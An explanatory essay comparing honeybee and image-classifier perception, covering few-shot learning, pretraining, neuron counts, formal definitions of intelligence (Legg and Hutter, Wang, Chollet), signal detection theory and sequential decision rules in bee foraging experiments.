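# Intelligence as decision-making from limited data, and how animal and machine perception compare

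## What is compared when an animal and a machine do the same task

Some definitions treat intelligence as the ability to make good decisions from the available data, which are usually limited. These definitions don't require neurons or language, so they can be applied to both animals and computer programs. Researchers give both the same kind of task, measure how much data and computation each needs, and see which decides better. Much of this work concerns perception, such as recognising objects, scenes and smells.

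A honeybee entering a small maze passes a picture of a flower, then meets four more pictures, one of which belongs with the first and has sugar water behind it. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, can face nearly the same problem when it gets one labelled picture from each category and has to place a new one. Eleni Shor, who posted as guicost on the forum LessWrong, compared these two cases. One measure for such a comparison is accuracy, the share of choices that are correct. Two learners can be equally accurate even though one needed ten examples and the other ten thousand, so the number of examples or trials matters too. A learner that reaches a given accuracy with fewer of them has higher sample efficiency. Computation is measured separately, usually in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Robustness is how well a learner's performance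 holds when conditions differ from those of its training, such as in fog or poor light. A learner can do better than another on one of these measures and worse on a different one. In guicost's reading, the bee needed fewer examples and the classifier needed less computation.

### How an image classifier learns

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, one or three for each pixel. Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel works badly, because moving a cat slightly to the left changes most of the numbers without changing the animal. A classifier therefore first converts the picture into features, a list of numbers that ideally stay similar across pictures of the same kind of thing. A decision rule then converts the features into a category. In most current systems, a neural network computes the features through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable numbers, called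 weights, determine which features it produces from a given picture.

Few-shot classification means sorting new pictures into categories using only a few labelled examples of each. An n-way k-shot task has n categories and k labelled examples per category. In guicost's example, the classifier gets two labelled pictures each of a cat, a lamb and a pig, which is a three-way two-shot task. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, give five-way one-shot and twenty-way five-shot as standard settings. The n × k labelled pictures form the support set, and accuracy is measured on a query set of other pictures from the same categories.

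In a toy version, the network produces only two features, ear pointedness and woolliness, each between 0 and 1. The two cats average (0.8, 0.2), the two lambs (0.3, 0.8) and the two pigs (0.4, 0.1). A new picture scores (0.7, 0.3). Its distance from the cat average is 0.14, from the pig average 0.36 and from the lamb average 0.64, so the classifier labels it a cat. Prototypical Networks, one of the three designs that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tested, work in roughly this way, but with many more features, most of which have no English name. The prediction for a picture x is g(f(x); S), where f computes the features, S is the support set and g is the rule built from it. The six pictures determine only g and give no information about where f came from.

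Training a network means running labelled examples through it, computing a loss (a number that grows with the errors), adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeating this many times. Training can continue on the few-shot task itself. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) describes adjusting an already trained model to minimise the loss on the support set, then testing it on the query set. Running a network takes much less computation than training it, because the weights stay fixed and the picture goes through once. For the classifier in the bee comparison, guicost estimated that running it on one picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 20 million FLOP.

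A reader of the post objected that the figure left out training, where most of the resources go. A full count would include training, but it is not obvious what to count for the bee. A bee choosing between pictures resembles a network being run, and the counterpart of training might be the bee's lifetime, the evolution of bees, or some of each. Guicost's intuition was that what a bee learns in its lifetime is closer to what some large models learn while running, with their weights fixed, than to training.

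Pretraining makes it even harder to count the examples a network has learned from. Designers normally train a network on a large general dataset before giving it a few-shot task, and the k in "k-shot" does not include those pictures. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues compared networks with and without various kinds of pretraining on eight image datasets, including photographs, handwritten characters, musical notation and medical scans. Pretraining on other categories from the same dataset as the test raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points. Few-shot benchmarks usually work this way, for example by pretraining on some species of bird and testing on others from the same collection. Pretraining on a different dataset raised accuracy by an average of 23.75 points. Much of what looks like learning from one example is knowledge from pretraining. These averages should not be applied to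 other systems, however, because all pictures had been shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels and the gains were much smaller for the two sets of ordinary photographs (13.43 and 9.97 points with pretraining from the same dataset).

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also pretrained networks without any labels, by making altered copies of each picture and training the network to recognise which copies belonged together. The average gain was 27.71 points, against 27.97 for labelled pretraining on other datasets under the same comparison. This suggests that young animals, which have no labels, could get a similar benefit from looking at the world. A learner's prior knowledge is whatever it brings to its first example, whether from evolution, earlier experience, pretraining or design. Engineers can inspect a network's training data, but most of a bee's history is unavailable to researchers.

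### How to put a question to an animal

An animal cannot read instructions, so experimenters build the question into the reward. In operant conditioning the animal gets food or drink only if it does a particular thing, such as landing on one picture and not another, and it comes to do that thing more often. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, describes the usual routine with free-flying honeybees. The experimenter marks a bee with a spot of colour, carries her to the training site and lets her drink sugar solution there until she comes back by herself. Only then do the pictures appear, so that she forms no uncontrolled associations with them. Correct choices now earn sugar. In the test that follows they earn nothing, because a rewarded test would be one more lesson. (Biologists call the first of these stages pre-training as well. It teaches the bee where to go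 and has little but the name in common with pretraining a network.)

If choosing the same picture is always rewarded, the experiment can show only that the animal tells that picture apart from the others. Matching to sample requires something more abstract. *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* describes the simultaneous version, in which the animal sees a sample and then two comparison pictures, one on either side of it, and is rewarded only for choosing the one identical to the sample. In the delayed version, the sample is out of sight when the animal chooses, so the animal also has to remember it. Giurfa puts the working memory of bees in such tasks at about five seconds.

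Experimenters often test bees in a Y-shaped maze, with the sample at the entrance and one comparison picture in each arm. In the experiments that *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* reviews, they switched the reward between the arms at random from visit to visit, so a bee gained nothing by always turning left. They could also reverse the rule and reward the picture that differed from the sample.

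A learning curve plots the share of correct choices against the number of trials. The level at which it flattens out is the animal's final accuracy, and the number of trials it takes to get there is a measure of sample efficiency. Many experiments require animals to reach a set accuracy before the main test. In one that Giurfa describes, bees first learned to pick the card with fewer dots. Once they passed 80% correct, researchers tested whether they would treat an empty card as having fewer dots than a card with one.

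An animal can produce a good learning curve just by memorising the training items. A transfer test uses items the animal never saw in training, to separate learning a category or rule from memorising its examples. Bees that had learned to match colours also matched black-and-white gratings when first tested on them, and bees trained on gratings matched colours. A classifier's query set is a weaker test of the same kind, because its pictures are new but come from the same categories as the labelled ones.

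Passing a transfer test does not show how the animal solved the task. Giurfa points out that some apparent categorising could rest on a simple mechanism. If all the rewarded patterns share an orientation, a link between the cells that detect this orientation and the reward would be enough, and it would also lead the animal to choose new patterns with the same orientation. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task ...* reports that bees can reduce such a task to a simple discrimination by making stereotyped flight movements and inspecting the parts of a pattern in sequence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes bees' transfer in matching tasks as perfect but leaves open whether a concept of matching or ordinary association explains it. How the animal solves the task hardly matters for comparing accuracy, but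 it matters a good deal for guessing what else the animal could do.

### What a score of 60% means

The score that random guessing would get is the chance level. With n equally likely options it is 1/n, so 60% correct is close to guessing when there are two options and well above it when there are four or five. A simple model puts a number on the difference. Suppose a learner knows the answer on a share s of trials and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then p = s + (1 − s)/n, which rearranges to s = (p − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n). For p = 60%:

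| Options | Chance level | Share s of trials on which the learner knows the answer | Probability that a pure guesser gets at least 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| 4 | 25% | 47% | 2% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 0.6% |

The last column depends on the number of trials as well as on the options. With two options, six right out of ten is little evidence of doing better than guessing, but guessing gets at least sixty right out of a hundred only about 3% of the time.

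This matters in practice when the bee chooses among four pictures and the standard machine benchmark has five categories. Under the guessing model, 60% with four options corresponds to about 57% with five. Guicost used another toy model, in which the learner has one yes-or-no detector for each category and all detectors share the same error rate, and got about 55%. These results are close enough that the choice of model makes little difference. Neither model accounts for how alike the options are, which probably matters more. For example, a learner may often confuse two kinds of flower but never mistake either for a landscape, so adding a fifth, very different option would hardly lower its accuracy.

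### Neurons, synapses and FLOP

A classifier's computation is easy to count in principle. A network unit with 1,000 inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 2,000 FLOP. The total for one picture is the sum over all units. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Brains consist of neurons, which are cells that send brief electrical pulses, and synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They do not appear to work by the same kind of arithmetic. A brain compute estimate is the FLOP/s that a computer would need to reproduce what a brain does. Such estimates often start from counts of neurons and synapses.

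Even the counts of neurons and synapses are uncertain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed the whole brain of one female fruit fly from electron microscope images. They found 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them, and put the brain's total synapse count at around 130 million. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, used isotropic fractionation and got an average of 199,380 neurons, over 40% more. In this method, researchers break brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stain them, count those in a few small samples under a microscope and scale up.

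"The bee brain" is an average over rather different animals. *Arthropod spatial cognition* puts the worker honeybee's neuron count at about 810,000, of which some 430,000 are in the optic lobes, which process input from the eyes. Other authors round the total to a million. Drones, the males, have about 1,150,000. The difference between the sexes is even larger in *Centris pallida*, a solitary desert bee. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, counted an average of 1.44 million brain cells in females and 0.89 million in males, including cells other than neurons.

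The mouse has more neurons than the honeybee and fewer than the human, but any single total for it relies heavily on estimates. When Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues (2018) set out to place every cell by algorithm in *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, neuron counts existed for only about 4% of brain regions, and estimates often differed by as much as a factor of three.

The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons for humans comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample shows only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. The same calculation gives 61 to 73 billion for a second study, of five elderly women. Nobody has explained the gap. On this evidence, a human has roughly 75,000 to 120,000 times as many neurons as a worker honeybee. Converting neurons to FLOP/s adds much more uncertainty, because it also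 requires assumptions about how often synapses are active and how much arithmetic it takes to imitate each one.

### From scores to forecasts

Guicost also used the bee comparison to adjust a forecast of when AI would transform society, a much broader question than how bees perform in a maze. Whether such an argument holds up depends on three questions. The first is what the definition measures when it equates intelligence with good decisions from limited data. The second is what comparisons between animals and machines show once prior knowledge, chance and the amount of computation used are taken into account. The third is what conclusions those comparisons support about when machines reach animal-level perception, meaning that a machine matches a named species on a named perceptual task under a stated limit on data, computation or conditions.

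## Definitions of intelligence as good decisions from limited data

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines "good decision" exactly. An agent has to choose an action, a, without knowing some fact about its surroundings, θ, but it has data, x, that bear on θ. A decision rule, δ, assigns an action to every possible set of data, so that a = δ(x). The loss, L(a, θ), measures how badly action a turns out when the fact is θ. The agent also has a prior, p(θ), the probability it gives to each possible value of θ before it sees the data.

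Data change these probabilities through Bayes' rule. The new probability, p(θ | x), is proportional to p(x | θ) × p(θ), where p(x | θ) is the probability of getting data x if the fact is θ. Statisticians call the result the posterior. The expected loss of an action is its average loss over all values of θ, weighted by the posterior:

expected loss of a = Σ L(a, θ) × p(θ | x), summed over all θ

The action with the smallest expected loss is Bayes-optimal for that prior and those data, and the best decision rule picks such an action whatever the data are. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set the problem up the same way, but maximise welfare instead of minimising loss.

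### One set of data, two sound decisions

A forager knows a patch of flowers where 55% of visits yield food. It has tried a new patch three times and found food twice. It has one more visit to make and must choose between the two patches. Let θ be the new patch's true success rate, and let the loss be 0 if the visit yields food and 1 if it doesn't. The expected loss is 0.45 at the known patch and one minus the posterior average of θ at the new patch.

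The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for an unknown rate. Beta(α, β) works roughly like a memory of α earlier visits with food and β without, and its average is α/(α + β). Each new visit adds one to the matching count. Beta(1,1) is flat, so it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After two visits with food and one without, it becomes Beta(3,2), with an average of 3/5 = 0.60, so the new patch is the better choice. A forager that expects new patches to be poor might start from Beta(2,8), which has an average of 0.20. The same three visits turn this into Beta(4,9), with an average of 4/13, or about 0.31, so the known patch is the better choice.

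Both foragers saw the same data, applied the same rule and made no mistake. Which of them does better depends on where they live. Suppose each samples a new patch three times, then makes one last visit to whichever patch it prefers. The share of last visits that yield food works out as follows:

| Habitat | Forager with the flat prior | Forager with the Beta(2,8) prior |
|---|---|---|
| All success rates equally common in new patches | 62.5% | 55% |
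| Success rates follow Beta(2,8), so new patches are mostly poor | 52% | 55% |

The flat-prior forager would rank higher if the test were run in the first habitat and lower if it were run in the second. Any intelligence score based on good decisions therefore depends partly on how well the learner's prior fits the test. More data reduce this dependence, but sometimes slowly. If the new patch kept yielding food on two visits out of three, the Beta(2,8) forager would need more than 30 visits before it switched.

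Expected loss also separates good decisions from lucky ones. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the money in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth, unknown to the player, it gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive, but yes was still the more intelligent answer given what the player knew.

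### When more data would not help

"Limited data" usually means too little data, but it can also mean data of the wrong kind. The economists Dominitz and Manski work on problems that don't shrink as the sample grows, such as surveys in which many people refuse to answer. If the refusal rate stays the same, asking more people gives no information about those who refuse.

A forager can have the same problem. Suppose it visits the new patch only in dry weather, two days in three are dry, and it finds food on 60% of its visits. Over all days, the patch's success rate is between 40% (no food on rainy days) and about 73% (food on every rainy day). More visits in dry weather would not narrow that range.

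If the forager must now pick one patch for all weathers, and the known patch still yields food on 55% of visits overall, the choice depends on the criterion. A Bayesian forager chooses the new patch if it expects to find food there on more than 45% of rainy visits, an expectation that has to come from its prior. The maximin criterion picks the action with the best worst case, which is the known patch, because its 55% beats the new patch's worst case of 40%. The minimax-regret criterion picks the action with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available choice. The new patch could fall short by 15 percentage points and the known patch by about 18, so this criterion favours the new patch.

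Dominitz and Manski do not consider any of these criteria more intelligent than the others. They place intelligence in an earlier step, drawing up a realistic list of the possible states of the world. People can make mistakes here by ruling out states without good reason, or by keeping so many that they ignore credible information. Dominitz and Manski admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligent" to "realistic". Still, Bayes' rule makes the first kind of error clear. It multiplies by the prior probability, so a state with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data are.

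### Definitions that build in the agent's limits

Finding the best rule can be much harder than stating it. The calculation for three visits to a patch takes one line of arithmetic, but no animal or computer could weigh every possible state of a whole landscape. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and early AI, argued in 1955 that human attempts at rationality are at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the ideal, because people can compute and predict only so much. Dominitz and Manski quote this passage, but they don't regard limited computation as a lack of intelligence. They point out that an abacus speeds up arithmetic but is not more intelligent than its user.

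Simon called the way limited agents make decisions bounded rationality. An agent that ignores a remote consequence because it can't work it out isn't irrational by this standard. However, the concept provides no way to score one agent against another. The computer scientist Pei Wang notes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that Simon used bounded rationality mainly to explain human behaviour and did not explicitly define AI by it.

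Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no complete procedure for solving a problem. Resources are insufficient when it has a procedure but can't run it, usually for lack of time. This is stricter than having bounded resources, because a bounded system could have enough resources if it took on only the tasks it can already do. Wang requires the system to be open to new kinds of task, which can arrive at any moment and whose solutions lose value with delay.

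Wang also uses "adapt" in a narrow sense. The changes must happen within one system's lifetime and depend on its own experience, so the evolution of a species doesn't count. Failed attempts do count, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past has adapted even if the future turns out to be different, much like the player in the game with the banknotes.

### One score across all environments

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this definition into a number, they have an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent can learn the goal from the reward without language, as animals do when trained with food. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the resulting score doesn't separate learning what the task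 is from being able to solve it, a drawback familiar to researchers who test animals.

Their formula for universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, a function from everything that has happened so far to the next action. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

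The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10 comes next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference on average.

A chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue gets a very low Υ because it does well in one complex environment and nowhere else. A crude program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. The formula does not measure how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition "superfluous, or wrong" and argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely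 because its brain was smaller. Sample efficiency affects the score, at least indirectly, because an agent that learns slowly can lose reward while it learns.

Wang objects that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or not. The agent with the highest possible Υ, a theoretical construction that Hutter named AIXI, basically considers all possibilities and picks the best. Wang thinks people don't usually call that an intelligent way to solve a problem. This is partly a dispute about words, but it affects any comparison of bees with classifiers, because if computation is part of the definition, a bee and a data centre with equal scores are not equally intelligent.

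The second objection concerns the weights. Dominitz and Manski point out that Υ has the form of a Bayesian expected welfare, with 2^(−K(μ)) as the prior, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Legg and Hutter concede that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program, and that changing this machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a prior, like the choice between Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,8). Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe Υ as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to build a practical test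 from it.

### What it took to acquire a skill

Developers can raise a program's score on a known task almost at will, by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore concludes that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure applies to a stated range of tasks and accounts for how hard it is to generalise to them. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies the measure to the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed. Pretraining, which helped greatly in Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' comparisons, would increase both the numerator and the denominator.

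Chollet wants tests to hold constant what a system already knows about the world, such as that objects persist when out of sight or that some things pursue goals. He counts built-in ways of learning as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective and says the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could fall on either side. A researcher comparing a foraging bee with a program would have to decide whether to treat the bee's navigation circuits as part of its intelligence or as prior knowledge to control for.

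Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale. People are good at finding short routes between points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule, which is to go to the farthest point next. Chollet argues that if human intelligence is this specialised, we can measure intelligence only relative to a range of tasks, and for AI he chooses the tasks that matter to humans. Those tasks don't suit bees, but his method of accounting for priors and experience can be applied to other tasks.

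One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though he accepts that this efficiency is a sign of it. His doubt seems right for animals as well, since a skilled old forager that has stopped learning still makes good decisions.

In a commentary in *Science* quoted by the magazine Nautilus, the biologists Lars Chittka and Stanley Heinze define intelligence as coping with unfamiliar situations through cognition, not through instinct or trial and error. Their examples include bumblebees that roll a ball into place and climb on it to reach nectar in an enclosure too cramped for flying. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports another experiment, in which 16 of 22 bumblebees passed a problem-solving test. This result is evidence of intelligence in Chittka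 and Heinze's sense only if the bees didn't find the solution by trial and error, so interpreting it also requires looking at their failed attempts.

The definition has two weak points. It uses the word "cognition", which Wang lists among the vague terms he warns against using to define intelligence. It also excludes trial and error, which conflicts with decision theory, where trying something is a way to get data. The forager that sampled a new patch three times was using trial and error, and it acted optimally on the results.

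The definitions differ in what they take into account:

| Definition | Data | Computation | Prior knowledge | Are good results enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Limits the agent, but gives no score | Limits the agent, but gives no score | Not separated from other knowledge | No score |
| Wang | Must be insufficient | Must be insufficient | Must not include a complete solution | No, the system must adapt |
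| Legg and Hutter | Indirectly, through reward lost while learning | Ignored | Not subtracted | Yes |
| Chollet | Counted as experience | Not one of the main terms | Knowledge counted, ways of learning not | No, the cost matters |
| Chittka and Heinze | Not counted, but trial and error is excluded | Ignored | Instinct is excluded | No, the route matters |

### A giant table and a good instinct

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a stored table. It could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. Nobody could build it, because even messages of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, have 27^100 or about 10^143 possibilities, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needed the machine to be logically possible to show that the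 right answers could come from a machine that seems to have no intelligence at all.

Expected loss alone can't exclude this machine. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible x, which makes it a table already, and if the entries minimise expected loss then the machine decides perfectly. Legg and Hutter accept this. If a system has a very high Υ, they don't care whether it works by a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. (A table that covered only English conversation would score low, for the same reason as Deep Blue.)

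Wang would call the machine unintelligent because it has all the knowledge it needs and never adapts. It doesn't meet Chollet's definition, because all of its skill comes from prior knowledge and it acquires none. It also doesn't meet Chittka and Heinze's definition, because no situation is new to it. Bounded rationality can't be used to judge the machine, because it concerns decisions made under limits that the machine doesn't have.

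The problem is easier in practice because real animals and programs have finite memories. A learner that had only memorised its training pictures would fail a transfer test. Block's machine would pass, but only because somebody had entered the new items beforehand. Pretrained networks raise the same concern on a smaller scale, since the test pictures may have been among the millions they saw earlier.

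A well-adapted instinct is a harder case. After three samples, an instinctive forager that always returns to the known patch, whatever it finds elsewhere, behaves exactly like the Bayesian forager with the Beta(2,8) prior. Even three successes out of three raise the Bayesian forager's estimate only to 5/13, so it also returns to the known patch. Both are Bayes-optimal in the poor habitat at that point. But after eight successes in a row, the Bayesian forager's estimate reaches 10/18, or 0.56, and it switches to the new patch, while the instinctive forager still returns to the known one.

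Wang treats instinct as the opposite of intelligence because it is a fixed ability, but he doesn't claim that intelligence always works better. In a stable environment an instinct is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one neither helps. Adapting is useful when conditions change slowly enough that past experience still applies. Chittka and Heinze exclude instinct from intelligence, and Chollet would treat it as built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter's formula gives an instinct credit wherever it works, but a fixed habit works in only a small share of all environments. Success in the animal's own habitat would be a much worse measure. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

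An experiment in an unchanging setting therefore can't distinguish an instinct from a learned response that produces the same behaviour. The experimenter has to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Why no learner wins on every problem

The two habitats are a small example of a more general result. Chollet summarises the no-free-lunch theorems as showing that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem, if all problems count equally.

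For example, suppose a learner watches three visits to a patch and predicts whether the fourth will yield food. If 1 means food and 0 means none, there are 16 possible sequences of four visits. Two of them begin with 1, 1, 0, one ending in 1 and the other in 0, so any prediction from that history is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other seven histories. Every rule that makes a definite prediction is therefore right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases, even a rule that always predicts against the trend.

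Learning becomes possible when some sequences are more likely than others. A flat prior over success rates already has this effect, giving four successes in a row a probability of 1/5, compared with 1/16 if all sequences are equally likely. The flat prior makes a strong assumption that the patch has some steady rate which past visits help to reveal, although it appears to assume nothing.

Some critics have argued that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems weight all environments equally, whereas their formula gives more weight to simple ones. Chollet agrees that the tasks that matter in our universe aren't an even sample of all conceivable tasks. He thinks the main lesson is that learning from data requires assumptions about the data, and that people learn some things quickly because they are born with suitable assumptions. This supports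 caution in comparing animals and machines. If a bee beats a classifier at telling flowers apart, the result holds for flowers and perhaps for similar tasks, but it gives little reason to expect the bee to do better at reading handwriting.

### McCarthy's objection

In his note *Defining intelligence* (1983), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called defining intelligence "not very fruitful" for AI and cognitive science. He argued that researchers need to identify a collection of mechanisms, such as tree search, pattern matching, learning from experience and logical inference, and analyse each separately. The programs of the time had only a few of these mechanisms, and he expected that others were still undiscovered.

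McCarthy then tried to describe intelligence anyway, saying that an intelligent entity is "good at" understanding what it observes about its situation and "good at" deciding what to do there given its goals. He put such words in quotation marks because he meant to leave them undefined. He thought that concepts like understanding and belief would connect with behaviour only as a group, just as physicists don't define a charmed quark by a single measurement.

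The usual reply is that comparing things requires a measure. Legg and Hutter close their paper with a 1992 passage in which W. L. Johnson asks for a definition of intelligence that applies to machines, humans and even dogs, so that researchers can tell whether one program is more intelligent than another and whether they are making progress. Legg and Veness also argue that, without a more precise definition, researchers trying to build generally intelligent machines will lack reliable ways to measure progress. Wang adds that researchers who dismiss the question of how to define intelligence still answer it implicitly when they choose their goals and tests.

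McCarthy's objection is strongest for people who want to build an intelligent system, because they can learn little from a formula like Υ about which parts the system needs. The reply is more convincing when the goal is to compare existing systems, since that does require a measure. The measure can be much narrower than intelligence as a whole. For a bee and a classifier, it could be the error rate on new pictures after one example of each category, reported with the computation each used and what is known about its earlier experience. Researchers can agree on these numbers even if they disagree about which is more intelligent.

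## Deciding when evidence is thin: the best rule and what animals do

The foragers in the previous section tried a new patch three times and then had to choose. Real animals usually have to decide when to stop looking as well. Another look at a flower may prevent a mistake, but it takes time and energy and gives predators another chance to attack. The best rule therefore has to balance accuracy against speed.

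### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory covers the simpler case of a single look. Suppose half the flowers in a meadow are good and half are bad, and each look gives a bee an impression of a certain strength. Good flowers tend to give stronger impressions, but some bad flowers give stronger impressions than some good ones. The bee lands whenever the impression is stronger than some level, called its criterion. It can err by landing on a bad flower or by passing up a good one.

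The theory separates how well the bee can tell the flowers apart from how willing it is to land. It usually assumes that the impressions from each kind of flower follow a bell curve, with both curves equally wide. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. If H is the share of good flowers that the bee lands on and F is the share of bad flowers that it lands on, then

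d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −[Z(H) + Z(F)]/2

Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. The criterion, c, measures bias. It is positive for a bee that is reluctant to land and negative for one that lands readily.

For example, one bee lands on 84% of good flowers and 16% of bad ones, while another lands on 50% and 2.3%. Both have a d′ of 2, but c is 0 for the first bee and 1 for the second. The second bee decides correctly only 74% of the time, compared with 84% for the first, because it is more cautious, not because its eyesight is worse. Its criterion minimises expected loss if landing on a bad flower does about 7.4 times as much harm as missing a good one, which is plausible if bad flowers are poisonous.

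### When to stop looking

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding when observations arrive one at a time. Suppose each look at a flower gives a bee a cue, "good" or "bad", that is right 80% of the time. A "good" cue is four times as likely to come from a good flower as from a bad one (0.8/0.2). The ratios for independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add. Each "good" cue adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to a running total, and each "bad" cue subtracts the same amount.

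This total is the log-likelihood ratio. If good and bad flowers are equally common, it is also the logarithm of the odds that this flower is good. To be right 95% of the time, the bee needs odds of 19 to 1, so the total has to reach ln 19, or about 2.94. A lead of two cues gives only 2.77, so the bee lands when "good" cues are three ahead and leaves when "bad" cues are three ahead.

A lead of three means odds of 64 to 1, so one decision in 65 is wrong. This is better than the target because the lead can only grow by whole cues. Each cue moves the lead an average of 0.6 steps in the right direction (0.8 − 0.2). The final lead is three steps in the right direction 64 times out of 65 and three in the wrong direction once, which averages 2.91 steps in the right direction. Dividing 2.91 by 0.6 gives an average of about 4.8 looks per decision.

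A bee that always took the same number of looks and went with the majority would need 11 looks to make as few errors as the sequential test. The sequential test needs fewer looks on average because it stops after three when the cues agree and continues only when they are mixed. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

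Their proof leaves the choice of threshold open. If the cost of an error is measured in looks, the best lead for the 80% cue is as follows:

| Required lead | Error rate | Average number of looks | Best when an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 3.3 to 14 looks |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 14 to 44 looks |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 44 to 154 looks |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | 154 to 584 looks |

Prior knowledge changes the starting point. If 80% of the flowers in the meadow are good, the bee starts one cue ahead, because those odds are also 4 to 1. With the same thresholds, it still makes one error in 65 decisions but needs 3.8 looks on average, exactly one fewer than without the prior knowledge.

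The rule also predicts that slow decisions will be exactly as accurate as fast ones, as long as all the cues are equally reliable and the threshold stays fixed. Three "good" cues in a row give odds of 64 to 1, and so do ten "good" cues against seven "bad" ones.

### Honeybees that accept or reject flowers

In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* (2023), MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues trained 20 honeybees on artificial flowers, which were small disks on plastic cups, in five colours. One colour offered sugar solution in every training trial in which it appeared, and the others did so in 66%, 50%, 33% and none of theirs. When a flower had no sugar, it held quinine, which tastes bitter. Each bee had 18 training trials, each with four disks of one colour and four of another. The best colour was blue for some bees and green for others, so that a natural preference for either colour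 would not decide the result.

In the tests, all the disks contained water. The easy test offered the always-sweet and the always-bitter colour. A second test weakened the evidence by using two new colours between blue and green, and a third paired the 66% and 33% colours, which the bees had never seen together. MaBouDi and colleagues filmed the first two minutes of each test and counted both landings and rejections. They counted a rejection when a bee came within 5 cm of a disk and left without landing.

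The bees did better than chance with the blended colours, but worse than in the easy test. They rejected more flowers than they accepted, and their acceptances were more accurate than their rejections. With the blended colours, correct and incorrect rejections were about equally common, but the bees still landed on the right colour more often than the wrong one. Macquarie University's *Bees make decisions better and faster than we do* reports that landings took an average of 0.6 seconds when the bees were confident of food, and that confident rejections were just as fast. The experiment did not test humans, despite the article's title.

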